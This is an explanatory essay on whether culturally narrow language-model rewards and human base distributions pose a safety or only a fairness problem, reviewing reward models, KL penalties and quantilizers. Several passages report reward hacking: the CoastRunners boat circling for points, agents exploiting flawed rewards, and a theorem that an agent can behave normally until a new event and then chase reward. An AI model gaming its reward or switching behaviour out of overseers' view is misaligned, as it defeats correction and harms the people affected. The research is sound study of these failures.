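# Is the cultural narrowness of language-model rewards a safety problem or only a fairness problem?

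## Language models as rewards, and what would make their narrowness a safety problem

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called an agent acts and receives a number called a reward. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that it takes highly rewarded actions more often. Engineers used to write the formula for the reward by hand. In the 2020s they began to use language models for some of the scoring. These are programs that learn from large amounts of human text and often also from people's ratings of their answers. A language-model reward is a score that a language model gives to an agent's action or answer, and that developers use to train or select the agent's behaviour.

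A language model used to score an agent's behavior reflects judgments about acceptable conduct from the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers, and those people are a narrow sample of humanity. The dispute is over whether agents that learn from these scores become dangerous when they act around the world, or only treat some people worse than others.

### From an action to a score

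*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a review of the field, credits *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) with the first use of a language model to design an agent's reward. In their method, a user describes the behaviour they want in a phrase or a few examples. The agent plays out an episode, such as a negotiation, and a small program turns the outcome into text. The language model, GPT-3, receives a description of the task, the user's wishes and the text of the episode, along with a question about whether the behaviour satisfied the user. A second small program converts the answer into a reward of 1 or 0, which the agent uses to update its policy before playing again.

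In that work, the user set the standard. In one experiment, the agent had to accept or reject a share of a sum of money. One simulated user would reject anything under 30 percent and another anything under 60 percent, and the model had to infer each user's threshold from examples. Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, left the standard to the model.

Wang's agent had to fetch a key and leave by a door in a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, and each step carried a small penalty. Some cells held things unrelated to the goal, and the agent was meant to avoid the objectionable ones: breaking a vase, killing a person, and taking a shower or changing clothes in public. GPT-3.5 scored these events from −10 to 10, replacing hand-written penalties. It received a short description of each event and was told that it was "a socially and morally aware person".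 The score became part of the reward. In some runs, it also set the chance that the agent would hold back from entering a neighbouring cell, which was 30 percent for a score of −3.

In the simplest grid, the vase stood on the shortest path. An agent using Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each position, hit the vase 215 times in 300 test episodes, while the agent with the language-model reward never hit it. In another grid, the agent avoided the shower and the change of clothes but went for a hamburger when the prompt placed the events in public, and went for all three when the prompt placed them in private.

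A grid with two paths, one through a person and the other through ten vases, caused more trouble. Killing the person scored −10, the lowest score possible for a single event, but each broken vase scored −3, so breaking all ten scored −30 and counted as worse than a death. Wang then had the model compare whole paths as well as single events. It preferred the path through the vases, and by episode 530 the agent no longer took the fatal one. The mistake came from adding up scores on a scale with a lower limit, so it would have misled the agent regardless of whose values GPT-3.5 had absorbed.

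Developers have since built more machinery around the same idea. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe scoring by rubric, a list of criteria c₁ to c_K for a task x. A scorer grades the agent's response y on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

The scorer may be a reward model, which is a language model trained further on human or AI preferences to output a number for each response. It may instead be a judge model, which is a general language model instructed to grade responses. Some developers write one set of principles, a "constitution", for all tasks. Shan and Shao point out that this assumes global principles transfer from one input to the next.

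A culture's judgment can enter the reward through the scorer, even when the rubric is neutral. Suppose an agent books appointments, and its rubric gives a weight of 0.7 to securing the booking and 0.3 to addressing the client appropriately. Two messages both secure the booking. The scorer gives the breezy first-name message 0.9 for appropriateness and the formal one 0.5, so the totals are 0.97 and 0.85. Training then makes breezy messages more frequent for all clients, whether they live in Osaka or Ohio. This preference came from the scorer, and reading the rubric wouldn't reveal it, because the wording favours neither style.

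Training usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, β·KL(policy ‖ reference). KL measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from a reference pattern, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The reference, or base distribution, is typically the model's behaviour before this stage of training, most of which it also learned from people. So the human prior, the assumptions about normal and acceptable conduct that a model absorbs from human text and ratings, can influence training through both the reward and the reference.

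The *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes language models that score behaviour directly from those that write a reward function as computer code. The code fixes the model's judgment at the time of writing, whereas a direct scorer makes a new judgment at every update. Agents also now produce more attempts than people can read. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how the field has turned to a second language model that reads the record of an attempt and predicts whether it succeeded, and how such judges tend to give credit for failures that the agent narrates well. If nobody reads the attempts, nobody can notice when the scorer has misread a local custom.

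### Why inherited judgment looked like a gain in safety

Hand-written rewards have often produced behavior their designers didn't want. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes an agent that researchers rewarded for its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The boat went round in circles, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race. This is an example of reward misspecification, a gap between what the reward scores highly and what the people affected would accept. The other familiar problem is side effects. An agent that takes the most efficient path to its goal will knock over a vase in its way unless someone has designed the reward to prevent it, and nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone.

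A language model seemed to offer the list ready-made. Kwon and colleagues expected that training on internet-scale text would give it "meaningful commonsense priors about human behavior", so that a user could ask for a "versatile" negotiator without writing a formula for versatility. Gabriel and Ghazavi report a similar proposal from alignment research, to give agents access to a large body of outside structure that fills the gaps in an explicitly stated goal. The human prior is such a structure. On this view, inherited human judgment is itself a safety feature, and any complaint about its narrowness has to be weighed against what the agent would do without it.

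The early evidence for the hope was thin. To check GPT-3.5's scores, Wang asked fifteen people to rate five events. The model's scores matched their average or fell within their range, except for eating food in public. Ratings for that event varied widely because some respondents pictured a restaurant and others a bus or train, while the model scored it as if it took place in a restaurant. The survey can show that the model's judgments are not eccentric, but not whose common sense they reflect, because it had only fifteen respondents and Wang reports nothing about their backgrounds.

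### Cultural narrowness

Cultural narrowness means that a human prior reflects some populations' judgments much better than others'. Psychologists call the best-reflected populations WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models over-represent the views of Western, English-speaking and otherwise privileged people. *CRISP* (2026) cites recent work that found existing reward models have limited ability to capture culturally grounded preferences.

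Narrowness in this sense is relative to a population, so a reward that is accurate for Ohio can still be narrow for the world. How narrow it is also depends on how one groups people. Most studies need a practical unit. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* uses the country, and its impact statement lists this choice among the risks of the approach. A country's average can hide much disagreement between its regions, classes and generations.

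### What "safety" and "fairness" can mean

Whether narrowness is a safety problem depends partly on how "safety" is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out rival accounts of the field. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harms from future systems, such as mass death or humanity's permanent loss of control. Under the Safety Conception, which they defend, a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. These harms don't have to meet a threshold of seriousness, so bias and invasion of privacy count as well as large-scale terrorism.

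They argue for the broad account by pointing to what small and large harms have in common. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions, which is what was in its training text, and a method for making models robust works in much the same way whatever the size of the harm. They answer the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophe by saying that work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority but would still come first wherever it promised the largest reduction in harm. That seems right as a matter of definition, but it assumes that funders can compare a small chance of an enormous harm with a steady supply of small ones. People who favour the catastrophic account expect that comparison to go wrong.

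Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss two senses of fairness. One concerns unequal quality of service, and they cite facial analysis and healthcare diagnostics that perform worse for women and for people who are not white. The other concerns unequal say. People have a right to contribute to decisions about technology that affects their lives, and a system that embodies principles they had no part in choosing wrongs them even if it works well. They could approve of everything it does and still object to being excluded from the choice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place questions of power and legitimacy outside AI safety because these have little to do with reducing harm.

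Neither account of safety settles the dispute in a useful way. If any harm counts, then an assistant that gives slightly clumsier advice in Amharic is a safety problem by definition, and the argument is over before anyone has looked at an agent. If only catastrophe counts, an agent that gets a few people killed through a misread custom falls outside the field, which few safety engineers would accept. It is more informative to look at the harm itself, and to put three questions to each route by which a narrow reward might cause one:

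- Is the harm severe or irreversible?
- Does the agent pursue a wrong objective, or does it pursue the right one less well for some people?
- Does the harm grow as the agent becomes more capable?

California's frontier-model statute, *California SB 53* (2025, archived by AGORA), sets a threshold for the most severe harms. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Qualifying incidents include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes carried out without human supervision, and escape from the developer's control. Harm well below that threshold can still be severe, and unequal service can cause it, as when a diagnostic system that works less well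 for some patients misses a fatal disease.

The question about objectives helps us distinguish two failures that look alike from outside. Suppose Wang's agent is in a communal bathhouse. If it can't make sense of the local description of the room, it will blunder about and provide poor service. But an agent that understands the room perfectly may still keep everyone away from the showers because its reward penalizes public showering as shameful. This second agent is competently pursuing the wrong objective. The harm in a bathhouse is trivial, but this is reward misspecification, as it was with the boat going round in circles.

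Poor comprehension tends to fade as models improve, but a wrong objective does not, and a more capable agent may find stranger and more effective ways to score highly on it. Gabriel and Ghazavi treat reward hacking and side effects as serious partly because such problems could scale to more powerful systems. However, a more capable scorer may also understand local norms better, so it matters whether the scorer improves as fast as the agent that exploits it.

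Anyone would call a route a safety problem if the answers to all three questions are worrying, and a fairness problem, which is no less important, if none are. Routes with mixed answers are harder to classify, especially when the objective is wrong and the harm is small today but might grow.

### The two positions, and what hangs on the label

Those who see a safety problem argue that an agent whose reward fits one culture will competently do unacceptable things where that culture's norms don't apply. They add that if many agents share such a reward, one set of values may spread everywhere and become hard to replace.

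Those who see only a fairness problem argue that the most serious risks from AI, such as engineered pandemics or loss of human control, are the same in every culture and arise in the same way. They accept that narrow rewards may serve many people badly and give them too little say, but think that correcting this would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Whether a problem is called a safety problem or a fairness problem has practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that a field's boundaries shape research priorities and influence which experts take part in public decisions. They want funders to support work that makes no claim about catastrophe, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The UK government went the other way in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced in a press release, *Tackling AI security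 risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change, and wrote in a letter published by UK Parliament (2025) that others were dealing with those matters. A researcher who wants to study culturally narrow rewards at the institute would therefore have a stronger case if they showed that such rewards bear on weapons, cyberattacks or crime.

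Release tests follow the same lines. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's model Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, so stronger safeguards were required. The California statute requires a large developer to publish a report summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must also list the languages the model supports, but it need not cover how well the model behaves in them. The EU's code of practice for AI providers is broader. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its safety chapter requires providers always to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capability and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a developer could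 examine a narrow reward under that heading without first showing that it might cause deaths.

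## How one population's judgments enter the reward

Before a language model scores anything, it has picked up judgments about conduct from its training text, from rated answers, and from the further training or the prompt that turns it into a reward model or a judge. In most current systems it is hard to tell whose judgments entered at which stage, but it was easy in one early line of research that took its norms from a comic strip.

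### A prior with one source

*Goofus and Gallant* is a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Its two characters face the same everyday situations, which Gallant handles properly and Goofus handles badly. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues used the strip to train a classifier of behaviour in *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019). They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the characters' names with pronouns. They labelled Gallant's actions "normative", meaning in line with what society expects, and Goofus's actions "non-normative". They trained BERT, a language model, on half of the sentences, and it classified 91 percent of the other half correctly. They acknowledge that the data captures only Western, and specifically American, values.

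The researchers also tested the classifier on plot ideas from a 1928 handbook for writers and on summaries of science-fiction stories. Crowdworkers in the United States judged which plot events were normative. Dropping the events they disagreed on left 555 of 900 from the handbook and 445 of 800 from the science fiction. The classifier got more than 80 percent of these right with no further training. So the comic's norms carried over to other kinds of story, at least for readers in one country and on the events they agreed about.

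Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, gave the classifier to agents that played text games. At each step, the agent chose from a list of commands. Crowdworkers had written a fuller sentence for each command, and the classifier read that sentence and returned two numbers: L₊, its confidence that the action was normative, and L₋, its confidence that it was not. The researchers combined these with the task reward in three ways:

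- GG-pos multiplied the task reward by L₊.
- GG-mix multiplied the task reward by (L₊ − L₋). If an action earned 1 point and the classifier returned 0.5 and 2, the agent received −1.5.
- GG-shaped left the reward alone. It multiplied the agent's own score for each available action by (L₊ − L₋) just before the agent chose.

In one game, the agent was a superhero who had to stop a bank robbery. It could do this quickly by beating an informant and shooting the robber, or slowly by doing the informant a favour and talking the robber into surrendering. An agent trained with only the task reward learned the quick way, while the GG-pos and GG-mix agents almost always took the slow way.

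Another game put the agent in a post office, where it earned points for stamping forms and gave up points whenever it stopped to help a customer or coworker. GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped, possibly because helping earned no task reward and multiplying zero leaves zero. GG-shaped helped far more often but collected only about 40 percent of the best task score. All three used the same classifier, so how strongly American manners influenced the agent depended on an engineering choice unrelated to American culture.

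The classifier was also crude. Averaged over the crowdworkers' phrasings, it leaned towards approving of making fun of others (0.324 for normative, 0.202 against) and disapproving of walking south (0.279 for normative, 0.365 against), which are norms no society has. With one of the three sets of phrasings in the superhero game, the agent reverted to a mixture of kind and violent actions. These mistakes are a separate problem from cultural narrowness. A better language model would probably remove them, but if it were trained on the same comic, it would reproduce the comic's manners more faithfully.

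Al Nahian and colleagues point out that one could train the classifier on another society's stories without changing the rest of the method. They concede that suitable collections are uncommon.

### Students, polls and moral datasets

Later work on text games drew on larger sources, and it became harder to say whom the norms represented. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues built a test from 25 adventure games by Infocom, a leading 1980s game company. Graduate students and computer-science undergraduates spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling actions. They labelled an action if at least one of five frameworks, including deontology, virtue ethics and utilitarianism, would count it as morally relevant. Each label recorded whether the action was good or bad, whether it affected the agent or others, and how serious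 it was on a scale from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. The works cited for the frameworks, which run from Aristotle and Justinian to Kant and Sidgwick, are varied but all Western.

The students' labels were used to grade the agents, but the score that shaped the agents' behaviour came from a language model. That model was trained on ETHICS, an earlier dataset of moral judgments that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as having high agreement across cultures. The model received each possible action as a bare sentence, such as "I take the lamp." If its score for immorality passed a threshold, the agent's estimate of the action's value dropped by 10, which in practice banned the action.

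The agent's immoral acts, weighted by seriousness, fell from 3.13 to 1.90 per episode, and it got about as far in the games as before. (Hendrycks and colleagues report a 64 percent fall in their text, but their averages give 39 percent.) When the researchers let the agent consult the students' labels directly, the figure fell to 0.13, so the learned score achieved only about two fifths of the reduction that the labels made possible. Some of the shortfall may come from the format. Taking a lamp can be theft or tidying up, depending on the house, and a bare sentence leaves out both the house and the country.

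Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, checked whether other people shared the students' judgments. They showed crowdworkers 210 labelled scenes, along with the turns that led up to each. The workers agreed with the students on whether the action was good or bad 67 percent of the time, but matched the full label, including who was affected and how seriously, only 24 percent of the time. They also disagreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People may agree fairly well on whether an action is bad, but a label such as "bad, degree 2" largely reflects the judgment of the person who assigned it, which is a reason for caution about any reward that grades conduct finely.

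Their own agent took its norms from Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million polled judgments about everyday situations. These came from five existing datasets, including ETHICS, so two agents with different scorers had learned partly from the same labels. Running Delphi at every step of a game would have taken too much computation, so the researchers instead used it to weight the training examples for a much smaller model that proposed actions. Each example's weight was proportional to 1 − P(bad), where P(bad) is Delphi's estimate of the probability that the action was bad in its context. An action with a P(bad) of 0.9 therefore counted a tenth as much as one with a P(bad) of 0. The agent then learned the game by choosing among the proposed actions.

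The agent behaved harmfully 25 percent less often than agents built with earlier methods. The polled judgments had already removed some of the actions it could consider, and few people would look for its norms there. The reward during play covered only the game's score, so someone who inspected it would find no moral content.

### What a reward model keeps from its base model

The standard way to build a scorer today is different. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, along with a verdict on which is better, and train a reward model to predict the verdicts. If the model gives the two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

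exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73 percent.

It is often unclear who gave the verdicts. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reported that the raters were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) notes that most human-written preference datasets since then don't include this information. GPT-4 gave the verdicts for three of the four chat models in that study, so those verdicts reflected the judgments of the people GPT-4 had learned from.

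The verdicts cover only the kinds of answer the raters saw. For other kinds, the reward model's scores depend on what it already contains, which is a lot, because developers almost always build it from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this base model remains in the reward model in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

Their method, exhaustive token search, gives a reward model a question and has it score every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, they had asked two reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained both models on the same preference data, but had built one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants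 of "Freedom".

The new study tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, on 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. For the main comparison, the researchers scored words from dictionaries that psychologists had validated. One dictionary separates agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "capability"), from communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends").

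For a question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for a question about the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The groups' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which psychologists call a medium effect, and the two groups overlap heavily. Even among the ten highest-scoring answers of the Llama-based models, communion words outnumbered agency words, by 3.67 to 2.33 on average. For the Gemma-based models, the figures were 5 and 0.

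Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the base models. They took a small Llama and a small Gemma and compared the probabilities that each gave to the dictionary's nouns as answers. The split was there in the versions trained to follow instructions, and also in the versions that had only been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text. They also compared whole families by asking what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. Up to a constant, that reward is proportional to

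log(p_Llama(y) / p_Gemma(y)),

where p(y) is the probability that a model gives to the answer y. They weighted this by how likely the models were to give the answer at all, so that rare junk tokens wouldn't dominate. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes, and the gap generally widened as the models grew. Anyone hoping that inherited leanings fade with scale will find no support in these two families.

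#### Whether more ratings remove the difference

To test whether preference data could remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models from a Llama with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma with 2 billion, keeping every other setting the same. On one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed only during about the first third of training, and never closed. They then varied the amount of data, using samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, which became small at roughly 100,000 comparisons.

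Other results were less encouraging. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the others remained after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, so it may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

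The results don't support reading agency and communion as Western individualism and its opposite, because Llama and Gemma both come from American companies and fall on opposite sides. Christian and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with any human population, and asked their questions in English. They showed that a reward model keeps some of the values of its base model, whatever those are. If pretraining text over-represents some populations, part of that slant could reach the reward in the same way, and ratings from a wider range of countries might only partly correct it. They did not test this. Their datasets were general, and ratings collected to correct a particular slant might need far fewer comparisons. The evidence also comes mostly from one-word answers, although earlier work with longer answers found similar patterns.

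### Which people a reward model agrees with

Finding out whose judgments a reward model reflects requires a comparison with people. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put survey questions to seven open reward models and had each model score every answer option. She converted the scores into shares. Scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 for three options, for example, become 40, 33 and 27 percent. She then compared these shares with the answers of a demographic group. Agreement is the average over all questions of

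1 − (distance between the two distributions) / (largest possible distance),

so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

The level of agreement depended more on the choice of reward model than on the choice of group. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations and opinions from people in several regions, agreement with all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. The ranking of groups by agreement varied less between models. On 493 Pew Research Center survey questions covering 60 groups, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) and age groups (0.80) but near zero for groups defined by US citizenship (0.05).

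Elle found the closest agreement with people from the American South who had less formal education, and people earning under $30,000 also ranked high. This is surprising given the "educated" and "rich" in WEIRD. The measure may explain part of the result. When a model gives the answers similar scores, its shares are nearly even and resemble those of any group whose members are divided. In training, however, a small lead for one answer can be enough to make an agent favour it. The Pew surveys also sample only people living in the United States, so they cannot show whether a reward model agrees with Americans more than with Nigerians.

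The prompt used to score Wang's grid-world agent mentioned a "socially and morally aware person" but named no particular society. A developer could name one, and Elle tested a version of this remedy, called steering, on reward models. She put a short description of a person before each question, told the model to answer as a member of a group, or included a question and answer that revealed the person's group. Steering had a detectable effect, but one too small to be useful. Her tests of the three methods reach significance (p < 0.001) with effect sizes between 0.064 and 0.148, although she concludes that steering had almost no statistically significant effect. In most cases, the models matched the target group better without the extra text.

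These were mostly models from 2024 or earlier, and a reward model learns to output a number, not to follow instructions. A current judge model might respond better to a prompt that names a community, but her results are a reason to test this before relying on it.

### From a biased reward to a biased agent

A slanted scorer matters for safety only if the slant affects what the agent does. Ryan and colleagues provide the evidence that most challenges the assumption that it does. They compared four open chat models with the earlier versions developers had built them from, and found that tuning had widened some gaps between populations.

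In a word-guessing game, the base models did about equally well with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. After tuning, they did better with all three, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1. On 245 survey questions, tuning moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but did not move them significantly relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. Llama 2 started 2.5 points closer to Nigerian answers than to American ones and ended 3.5 points closer to American ones.

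Rewards can't fully explain these effects. Most of the dialect gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. The developers of two of the four chat models trained them directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Some effects also weren't losses for people outside the United States, since reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested. For Tülu, a supposedly English chat model, the researchers traced the gain to the 13 percent of its training examples that were in other languages.

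Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model behind a chat model called Starling score 181 countries as answers. On average, it placed the United States above every other country except Morocco. For the countries covered by a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking had a correlation of 0.926 with the preferences of American adults. But the chat model trained on this reward did not adopt its ranking, and instead ranked countries much as its base model, Mistral, did.

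Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries rarely came up in training, so the reward had no chance to affect the agent's answers to them. This makes sense, because the scorer rates only what the agent produces and so can't reward or penalize opinions the agent never expresses.

The evidence is thin, however, because it covers only one reward model and one chat model. The researchers also used published models, so they could not change the reward and observe the effect. For the chat models, they ranked countries differently, by how well each model could predict the sentence containing the country's name. This depends partly on how common the name is in the training text, which could make a tuned model look more like its base model than it is.

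Whether a biased reward model produces a biased agent depends partly on whether the agent meets the relevant situations in training, and whether its behaviour there varies enough for the reward model to prefer one version over another. An agent that books appointments writes a greeting in every training episode, so a reward model's preference for casual first names can be reinforced thousands of times, while the way it scores statements about Turkmenistan may never affect the agent. Some developers skip this training and use the score to pick the best of several finished answers. The reward model's preferences then decide the outcome directly, including on questions that nobody thought to train on.

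## Which humans a "human-like" standard describes

The KL penalty, which keeps an agent close to a largely human base distribution, is partly a safety measure. Hardly anyone would poison a reservoir to meet a sales target, so an agent that stays close to ordinary human behaviour should avoid such acts too, even if an error in its reward favours them.

Pure imitation takes this idea furthest, because the agent's only goal is to produce what safe humans would produce. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that there is no reason to expect such an agent to become more capable than the people it copies. Developers who want a more capable agent use a reward to move its behavior away from what humans would do, but they limit how far it can move.

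### How the base distribution restrains the reward

If training perfectly maximizes the average reward minus the penalty β·KL(policy ‖ reference), the agent ends up with this policy:

π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · exp(r(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

Here s is the situation and a is an action. π₀(a | s) is the probability of the action under the base distribution, and π(a | s) is its probability under the trained policy. r(s, a) is the reward, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the agent to the base. Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Christian and colleagues write the same formula with β inverted, so a large β in their version means a weak hold.)

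Suppose 90 percent of the base population does A in some situation and 10 percent does B. The trained agent is equally likely to do either when

0.9 · exp(r_A / β) = 0.1 · exp(r_B / β),

so B needs a reward advantage of β·ln 9, or about 2.2β. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, B must score 0.22 higher than A just to draw level.

Now suppose the base comes from a community where 90 percent do B. With no reward advantage, the agent does B 90 percent of the time, and the same advantage of 2.2β raises that to 99 percent. Two developers could use an identical reward and get very different agents because their bases came from different communities.

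The protection against extreme acts comes from the same arithmetic. An act with a probability of one in a billion under the base needs an advantage of about 20.7β to become as likely as the usual one. With the numbers above, the largest possible advantage is 10β, so no reward can make the act that likely. But an advantage of 10β would still make it about 22,000 times likelier than under the base, and an agent that faced the choice a million times would do it about 22 times. The protection is therefore strong but not absolute, and it weakens quickly as β shrinks.

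The formula also treats conduct that is rare because people avoid it the same as conduct that is rare because the people who practise it are missing from the data. If a respectful form of address appears in one in a thousand cases in the base, it needs an advantage of 6.9β over the usual form, even in a town where everyone uses the respectful form.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to combine a human base with a goal. Her quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, suggests weighting the actions by how likely a human is to perform them. With q = 0.1, the agent then acts as a person would in the best tenth of cases, as measured by the goal.

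Because the agent picks from a fraction q of the base, it can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the base does. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where D is the base distribution and Q is the quantilizer's. Now give each action a cost c(a), zero or more, for harm that the goal fails to mention. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's guarantee:

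expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the base

A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the people it copies, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even if nobody knows in advance what the harms are.

Communities rate the same conduct differently, so the cost of an agent's actions depends on who bears it. For example, an agent with q = 0.1 might schedule home repairs, where a serious offence costs 1 and anything else costs 0. By the base population's own standards, one in a thousand of its ordinary ways of scheduling a repair is a serious offence. The base cost is therefore 0.001, and the guarantee caps the agent's cost at ten times that, or 0.01. Another community objects to more of the same conduct, such as sending a technician during prayers, and counts one in fifty of these acts as a serious offence. For them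 the base cost is 0.02 and the cap is 0.2, or one serious offence in every five repairs. The agent's actual cost reaches the cap only if all the offensive acts fall in the top tenth of its ranking. That could easily happen here, since the agent ranks schedules by speed and waiting for prayers to end is slow.

For a catastrophic act, the cap barely changes from one community to another. It depends on how often the base population does something and on how bad the affected people think it is. Only the second varies with the community, and almost everyone agrees about mass killing. If one act in a billion in the base would kill many people, the quantilizer's rate of such acts is at most one in 100 million, whichever community does the rating.

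The guarantee is weakest for ordinary conduct because of one of its assumptions. Carey requires that the demonstrated behaviour's average loss from anything that the reward omits be no more than some number k, and the guarantee then allows for a loss of k/q. *When to use quantilization* reasons that teachers may leave some failures out of a reward, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is sensible when the teachers and the people affected agree on what a mistake is. When they don't, a teacher can do something every day that others find offensive and never think to penalize it.

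MIRI adds that a quantilizer depends strongly on the choice of base, and that it does badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Carey ran smaller experiments in three simulated games. Agents that maximized a flawed reward exploited the flaw, and quantilizers did better at the real task in all three games but clearly beat plain imitation in only one. The human base was Carey's own play in one game, and Carey's and a student volunteer's in another. That is reasonable for making a simulated figure hop, but it shows that "human" in a result of this kind can mean only one or two people.

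### A prediction of people is not people

Current language models start from a base model that predicts what people would write, and its predictions don't exactly match what people do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can go wrong because of this difference. Suppose the trusted humans never do X, but the predictor gives X a tiny probability because it can't rule X out. An agent that copies the predictor's probabilities, including the one for X, has a KL distance of zero from the predictor and an infinite distance from the humans.

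Their main theorem concerns events that are new in the agent's history. An ideal predictor can't be sure how people would behave after such an event, so it has to assign some probability to every behaviour that a short computer program can describe, including doing whatever earns the most reward. An agent can therefore act normally until something simple and unprecedented happens, and then switch to pursuing reward at a small KL penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the descriptions of the reward and the event, and not directly on how much human data the predictor was trained on. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still unprecedented, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

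Cohen and colleagues admit that systems of the time were too weak to show this failure precisely. But when they trained an agent with Mixtral, a large open model, as its base, the agent exploited the model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the results bad but not catastrophic.

Sampling more of humanity would not fix this weakness, because the theorem holds even if the humans in the data would never behave that way, whatever country they live in. The paper proposes a predictor that asks for help when it is uncertain, but says the tools to test it don't exist yet. Culture may still affect where the weakness shows up. A land dispute before a village council might be routine for millions of people and nearly absent from a model's training text, so the model would have to guess where local people would not. This example extrapolates from the theorem, which deals with entirely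 new events.

### The people behind "human"

Psychologists had the same problem with the word "human" before AI researchers did. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) in 2010, in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, to criticize researchers who studied people in such societies and drew conclusions about all humans. These samples are unusual as well as narrow. According to later work by Henrich and others, people in WEIRD societies tend to be more individualistic and more trusting of strangers, and less deferential to authority or loyal to their local group. They even differ in their susceptibility to visual illusions, which sounds purely mechanical.

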